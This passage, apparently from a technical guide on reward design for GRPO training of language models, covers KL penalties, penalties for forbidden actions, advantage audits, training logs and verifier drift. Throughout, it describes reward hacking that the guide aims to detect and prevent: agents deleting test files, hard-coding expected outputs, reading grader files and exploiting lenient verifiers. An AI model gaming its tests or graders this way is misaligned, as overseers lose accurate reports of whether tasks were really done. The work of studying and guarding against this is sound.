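| Qwen3-4B | 29.4% | Collapsed | 46.5% | 41.1% |
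| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.1% | Collapsed | 51.3% | 63.9% |

Putting the KL penalty in the reward failed on all three models. FRPO had a large lead on the biggest model but trailed the ordinary KL penalty in the loss on the 4-billion-parameter model, so its more accurate gradient does not guarantee a better result.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and compared two ways of estimating KL from sampled tokens, K1 and K3. K1 is the log ratio. K3, the usual choice in GRPO, is $r - 1 - \log r$ with $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which is never negative.

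| Estimator | Position | Expected gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Putting K1 in the reward is the only option that gives a correct gradient, and it also produced better models. K1 in the loss adds noise but has no effect on average, because its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline term does.

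The two studies normalize differently. Shah and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other answers but do not divide by a standard deviation. Without the division, the penalty keeps its weight inside the reward, and the expected update is the same as if the trainer had added the penalty afterwards, as FRPO does. The collapses that Yao and colleagues saw therefore probably come from combining KL in the reward with GRPO's division, though neither study tested this by changing the division alone.

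K3 in the loss remains a reasonable default for GRPO, although its gradient doesn't quite match the intended penalty. That penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a policy for choosing tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K3 in the loss has the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which mainly penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model. Using half the squared log ratio in the loss gives the correct gradient for the reverse divergence at each token.

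### Penalties for forbidden actions

A fixed penalty discourages an action only if it exceeds the average reward the action would gain. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 for a pass and loses $c$ if it deletes a test file. Deleting the file raises the average reward whenever it increases the chance of passing by more than $c$. That chance can rise by at most 1, so with a penalty above 1, deletion always lowers the average reward, provided the verifier always detects it. If the verifier detects only a share $d$ of deletions, the average penalty is $dc$, so $c$ has to exceed $1/d$.

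Under GRPO, a much larger penalty has side effects. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass, three fail honestly, and one deletes the file and fails:

| Rollout | Advantage, penalty of 1 | Advantage, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | +0.90 | +0.50 |
| Honest failure | −0.54 | +0.21 |
| Deletes the file | −1.98 | −2.62 |

Making the penalty ten times as large increases the push against the deletion by only a third. It also causes training to start reinforcing honest failures and shrinks the gap between passing and failing from 1.44 to 0.28. Normalizing the penalty separately, or applying it after normalization, would protect the correctness signal.

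If all eight rollouts delete the file, they all receive the same penalty, and subtracting the mean cancels it. No penalty, however large, can then correct something the policy always does. Software that blocks the action works regardless of how the rollouts compare, so it is the better safeguard for anything an agent must never do.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

Sometimes a designer knows how much of something is acceptable but not what price would achieve it. A constraint states the limit directly: maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost, such as the share of rollouts with a forbidden action, at or below $d$. The trainer then adjusts the price, known as a Lagrange multiplier, after each batch:

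$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the cost measured in the batch and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a limit of 1 percent, a measured rate of 5 percent and $\eta = 1$, the price rises by 0.04. It keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, and it falls when the policy has room to spare. Under GRPO, the trainer should apply the price after normalization. Inside the reward, it would cancel in any group with a single verdict, and raising it would change nothing there.

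ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), the method of Lee and colleagues, works in a similar way, with accuracy as the quantity it protects. It starts with a weight of 0.02 on brevity and raises it by 2 percent at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy falls by two points or more over 100 steps, it cuts the weight by 5 percent at a time. It also measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers. The trained model scored 88.4 percent on MATH-500, close to its starting accuracy, and used 2,134 tokens per answer, 62 percent fewer than at the start. The fixed penalties in the same study had a weight of 0.3, so ACOER's lower starting weight may explain part of the difference in results.

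A constraint on average accuracy can still allow accuracy to fall on some problems. ACOER kept overall accuracy almost unchanged, but accuracy on the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

An earlier stage of Vollmer's training had a larger loss of this kind. His trainer lowered the limit on answer length whenever very few correct answers were cut off, reducing it from 49,152 to 20,480 tokens. Three quarters of the prompts asked for formatting or tool calls, which need little reasoning, and none were about science. By step 198, the score for following instructions had risen from 71.1 to 84.5 percent, while the score on GPQA Diamond had fallen from 52.0 to 43.4 percent. Vollmer blames the mix of prompts, because rewarding brevity on simple tasks also shortened the model's reasoning about science. The rule for lowering the limit could not detect this damage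 because it counted only correct answers to these prompts.

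## Checking the signal before and during training

A reward that works early in training can go wrong once most answers pass. Many of the faults described so far are visible in the advantages, so a designer can find them before training by running made-up groups of answers through the trainer's reward and advantage code. This requires no model and almost no computing time.

### Building the test groups

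The designer starts by listing the kinds of answer the policy could give. For a coding task, these might be a correct program, a correct one that is long or ignores the required format, an almost correct one, a serious attempt that passes no tests, and a program that copies the expected outputs into its code. The list should also include a program that runs but ignores the problem, which the models in *Agnostics* learned to write for partial credit.

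According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, penalizing answers cut off at the token limit adds noise to the reward, while leaving those answers out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

The designer then combines these answers into groups that are all wrong, mixed, nearly all correct, or all correct. The last two kinds matter even if the starting policy never produces them, because the policy will produce them if training succeeds.

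The groups should go through the trainer's own code, since libraries differ in how they compute the standard deviation and in what else they do to the advantages. A pass-or-fail group makes a good first test because the right output is known. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) lists GRPO's advantages for groups of eight:

| Correct answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
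|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a correct answer | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

If the trainer divides by a batch-wide scale, each group's advantages depend on the other groups in the batch, so the designer has to run several groups together in a realistic mix.

The advantages should meet four conditions:

1. A better answer never has a lower advantage than a worse one in the same group.
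2. No answer that the designer would accept has a clearly negative advantage.
3. The gaps between advantages match priorities that the designer wrote down beforehand.
4. A group with nothing to teach gives advantages of zero or close to it.

The second condition can be too strict when a designer wants shorter answers. In GR³, Li and colleagues required a nonnegative advantage only for a correct answer of average length. Weakening their length factor further brought no consistent gain.

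For the third condition, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) offers two test groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The paper's own trainer multiplies by 6 instead of dividing, so the best answers get +3 and +0.3. In a diagnostic run, the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. The two versions also differ in step size, which may explain part of the result.

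### An audit of the eight programs

Suppose the designer wants working programs and cares about format and length only as tiebreakers. The reward is the fraction of tests passed, plus 0.1 for putting the program in a marked code block, minus 0.1 times the share of the length limit used. The test suite can find the program with or without the block. In the table, the eight programs from the earlier example have formats and lengths that make it somewhat hard for this reward to rank them as the designer wants.

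| Tests passed | Code block | Share of length limit | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 70% | 0.93 | +1.30 |
| 9 | Yes | 30% | 0.97 | +1.41 |
| 6 | Yes | 40% | 0.66 | +0.59 |
| 6 | No | 60% | 0.54 | +0.27 |
| 3 | Yes | 50% | 0.35 | −0.23 |
| 0 | Yes | 10% | 0.09 | −0.92 |
| 0 | Yes | 50% | 0.05 | −1.03 |
| 0 | No | 90% | −0.09 | −1.40 |

The reward fails the first condition because the program that passes nine tests has a higher advantage than the correct one. Format and length can together change the reward by up to 0.2, as much as passing two more tests. The reward also fails the third condition. The designer meant the code block to be a tiebreaker, but it adds as much as the tenth test does, which is 0.1 to the reward, or 0.26 to the advantage at this group's standard deviation.

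Later in training, suppose all eight programs pass every test and use the code block. Only their lengths differ.

| Share of length limit | Programs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.08 | +1.39 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.07 | +0.88 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.06 | +0.38 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.05 | −0.13 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.04 | −0.63 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.01 | −2.14 |

The longest program is correct, and its reward of 1.01 is higher than any reward in the first group. Yet training pushes against it harder than against the worst program in that group, which passed no tests. This happens because the length weight cancels, as described in the previous section.

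This fault is easy to miss when nearly all the programs in a group are correct. If one of the programs at 40 percent of the limit had failed every test, the longest program would have had an advantage of +0.25. Its advantage drops to −2.14 only when no failures remain in the group. Eight failed programs with these lengths would get the same advantages as the eight correct ones.

Two changes correct both faults. Reducing the code block bonus and the length penalty to 0.02 each ensures that together they can never outweigh a test. Dividing by a fixed 0.38, close to the first group's standard deviation, keeps small reward differences small.

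| Program | Original advantage | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes ten tests, first group | +1.30 | +1.47 |
| Passes nine tests, first group | +1.41 | +1.28 |
| Shortest, all-correct group | +1.39 | +0.01 |
| Longest, all-correct group | −2.14 | −0.02 |

The longest correct program would still get −2.14 with only the smaller weights, and the nine-test program would still rank first with only the fixed divisor.

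The new length penalty is probably too weak to shorten programs much, which suits its role as a tiebreaker. A designer who wants noticeably shorter programs has to decide how much accuracy to give up for them. The program that passes nine tests also still earns nearly as much reward as the correct one, because the reward depends on the fraction of tests passed. If a near miss has little value, that part of the reward needs to change too.

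### A fault that appeared as training succeeded

The two-level length reward that Vollmer used for the Metis-1.6 models would have failed the same kind of audit. In a group of eight correct answers, the four short ones earn 1 and the four long ones earn 0.5. The mean is 0.75, so the long answers have negative advantages even though they are correct.

During the Logos run, the length budget fell to 1,240 tokens. Vollmer argues that the model declined because valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens received negative advantages, not because of the limit on response length.

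The pass rate was rising, so a reward curve would have hidden the problem. Logging the share of correct answers with negative advantages would have revealed it. For groups of eight under this rule, that share is about 5 percent at a pass rate of 40 percent, 20 percent at 60 percent, and 46 percent at 90 percent.

### What to log during training

| Measurement | Reading | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
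| All-wrong groups | Share stays high | The prompts are too hard, or the verifier cannot find the answers |
| All-correct groups | Share rises | Little is left to learn, and small reward terms may take over |
| Mean and spread of each reward component, after weighting | A minor component varies more than correctness | That component is driving the updates |
| Correct answers with negative advantages | Share rises | Another term is working against correctness |
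| Entropy (how varied the policy's token choices are) | Falls toward zero, or rises sharply | Answers are becoming identical, or increasingly random |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Rises while accuracy does not | The policy is changing without improving at the task |
| Answer length | Changes suddenly | The policy has found another way to earn the reward |
| Score from a stricter verifier | Falls behind the training score | The policy is exploiting the training verifier or drifting |

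The first measurements use only the rewards the trainer already has. Bay and Yearick point out that the trainer can compute the standard deviation of a group's rewards without knowing the true pass rate.

All-wrong and all-correct groups should be counted separately because their combined share can stay the same while the mix changes. In the prompt-selection experiments by Singh and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B, about half of the groups were all wrong or all correct, and so gave no training signal, whether the trainer used ordinary GRPO or chose prompts with a predicted pass rate near 85 percent. With ordinary GRPO, 36 percent of groups were all wrong and 14 percent all correct, while prompt selection nearly reversed those shares. Accuracy was 44.0 percent with ordinary GRPO and 46.4 percent with prompt selection.

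A rising total reward can hide a failing component. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and the evaluation score falls, Verma first checks each reward component separately, then audits the model's behavior. When the reward stays at zero, the checks include the code that extracts the answer.

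Either a rise or a fall in entropy can indicate a problem. Joarder and colleagues trained models on each of their two rewards separately. The confidence reward drove entropy down to between 0.03 and 0.17 and produced templates of about 100 tokens, while the agreement reward raised entropy and made answers longer.

Tracking answer length can reveal some failures that don't show in the reward curve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to pick the better of two research ideas. After about 23,000 steps, its answers became much longer and the reward collapsed. The reward then returned to its earlier level, but the answers shrank to nine tokens because the model had stopped reasoning and wrote only what it needed to earn the reward.

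Training can also fail with almost no change in answer length. When Singh and colleagues gave the step-level reward too much weight, accuracy halved and entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, but answer length stayed within 1 percent of its value in the healthy runs.

Someone also has to read the rollouts. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the team audited its training runs every one to three days. Each audit covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments. Automated searches looked for agents reading the grader's files or fetching code from hosting sites. A large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score usually meant that a constant answer could earn that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team rebuilt the final work from the edit history and checked what it actually did.

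### Drift under a lenient verifier

Singh and colleagues found that some models gradually stopped boxing their final answers during mathematics training. The default verifier looked for a boxed answer but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box, so its scores did not reveal the change. The drift became visible under a strict verifier that accepted only boxed answers. One Qwen3-4B run ended with 81.4 percent accuracy under the default verifier and 0.4 percent under the strict one.

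They counted an evaluation as drifted when the two scores differed by more than 10 points. The table shows ordinary GRPO runs trained with each verifier:

| Training setting | Drifted, default verifier | Drifted, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, hardest problems | 16 of 204 evaluations | 0 of 204 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, twice the token budget | 33 of 396 | 0 of 792 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, twice the learning rate | 49 of 408 | 0 of 408 |

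The models drifted in none of the 2,196 evaluations after retraining with the strict verifier, including evaluations from runs with prompt selection. Llama models trained only with the strict verifier drifted in 1 of 1,632 evaluations.

The strict reward did not lower accuracy, even when the lenient verifier measured it. On Qwen3-0.6B with twice the budget, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the strict reward. On Qwen3-4B it was 0.8 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.9 to +3.6.

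This probably happened because the default verifier gave no extra reward for boxing the answer. An added reward term can make matters worse by favoring answers without the box. With a length reward, two of three Qwen3-4B runs stopped boxing their answers, and their scores under the strict verifier fell to 16.5 and 7.7 percent.

Drift can also distort comparisons between methods. In one study on Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt selection was ahead by 25 and 22 points in two drifted GRPO runs under the strict verifier, but the differences for the same runs were less than one point under the default verifier.

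The strict verifier should therefore supply the reward if it rarely rejects good answers and doesn't take too much compute to run. The designer then needs another check that isn't used in training, since the policy may learn to exploit the strict verifier too.

An expensive verifier can check a random sample of the answers that passed. If it finds no false passes among 100, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses a strong verifier to measure how often training rollouts exploit a weaker one, and also tests ways to use a limited number of its verdicts as corrections. In one design, a pass earns $a$, a false pass should earn $c$, and the strong verifier checks each pass with probability $q$. A false pass that it catches earns $a + (c-a)/q$, so the average reward for a false pass is

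$$(1-q)\,a + q\left(a + \frac{c-a}{q}\right) = c$$

With $a = 1.2$, $c = 0.2$ and one in ten passes checked, a false pass that the verifier catches earns −8.8. This reward gives the right gradient on average if the trainer only centers the rewards. If the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation, the −8.8 raises that deviation and so shrinks the differences between the other rewards in the group.

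### Comparing two reward scales fairly

Training rewards on different scales are not comparable, so the two models have to be compared on the original goal. For the eight programs, that goal is the share of new problems the model solves with a program that passes every test. Both models need to be tested on the same problems with the same strict verifier, and on enough problems to tell them apart. Verma describes a ranking from 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

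Both runs should also have the same compute, because runs with the same number of updates can use very different amounts of it, as happened with the step-level rewards. Each scale needs its own tuned learning rate, with the same number of settings tried for both.

The length of the comparison also matters, because a short trial can favor the wrong setup. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Singh and colleagues compared GRPO at twice the usual learning rate with prompt selection at the usual rate. GRPO led by 3.3 to 3.9 points during the first quarter of the token budget but finished 4.0 points behind.

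Several random seeds are necessary because identical setups can give quite different results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model on Greek reasoning examples three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This was supervised training, but the calculation they draw from it applies to reinforcement learning too. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5 percent level with a 90 percent chance of success, each setup needs about

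$$n \;\geq\; 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per setup, and one of 3.2 points takes about 40.

Pairing the runs can reduce this number. If both setups get the same prompts in the same order under each seed, some of the noise cancels in the difference between them. The factor of 2 then drops out of the formula, and $\sigma$ becomes the standard deviation of the paired differences. In one study by Singh and colleagues, this standard deviation was 1.6 points, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 27 pairs, and a two-point difference about 7.

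A promising result should also replicate on new seeds. Prompt selection improved Qwen3-1.7B by one point across six seeds (p = 0.033), but the gain disappeared across eighteen new ones.

Comparison with a run trained on random rewards can show whether the reward itself caused an improvement. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their model with verifiable rewards, the share of answers that skipped the requested format fell from 24 to 2.5 percent. That share stayed flat in the random-reward run, so the improvement came from the verifier's verdicts and not just from more training.
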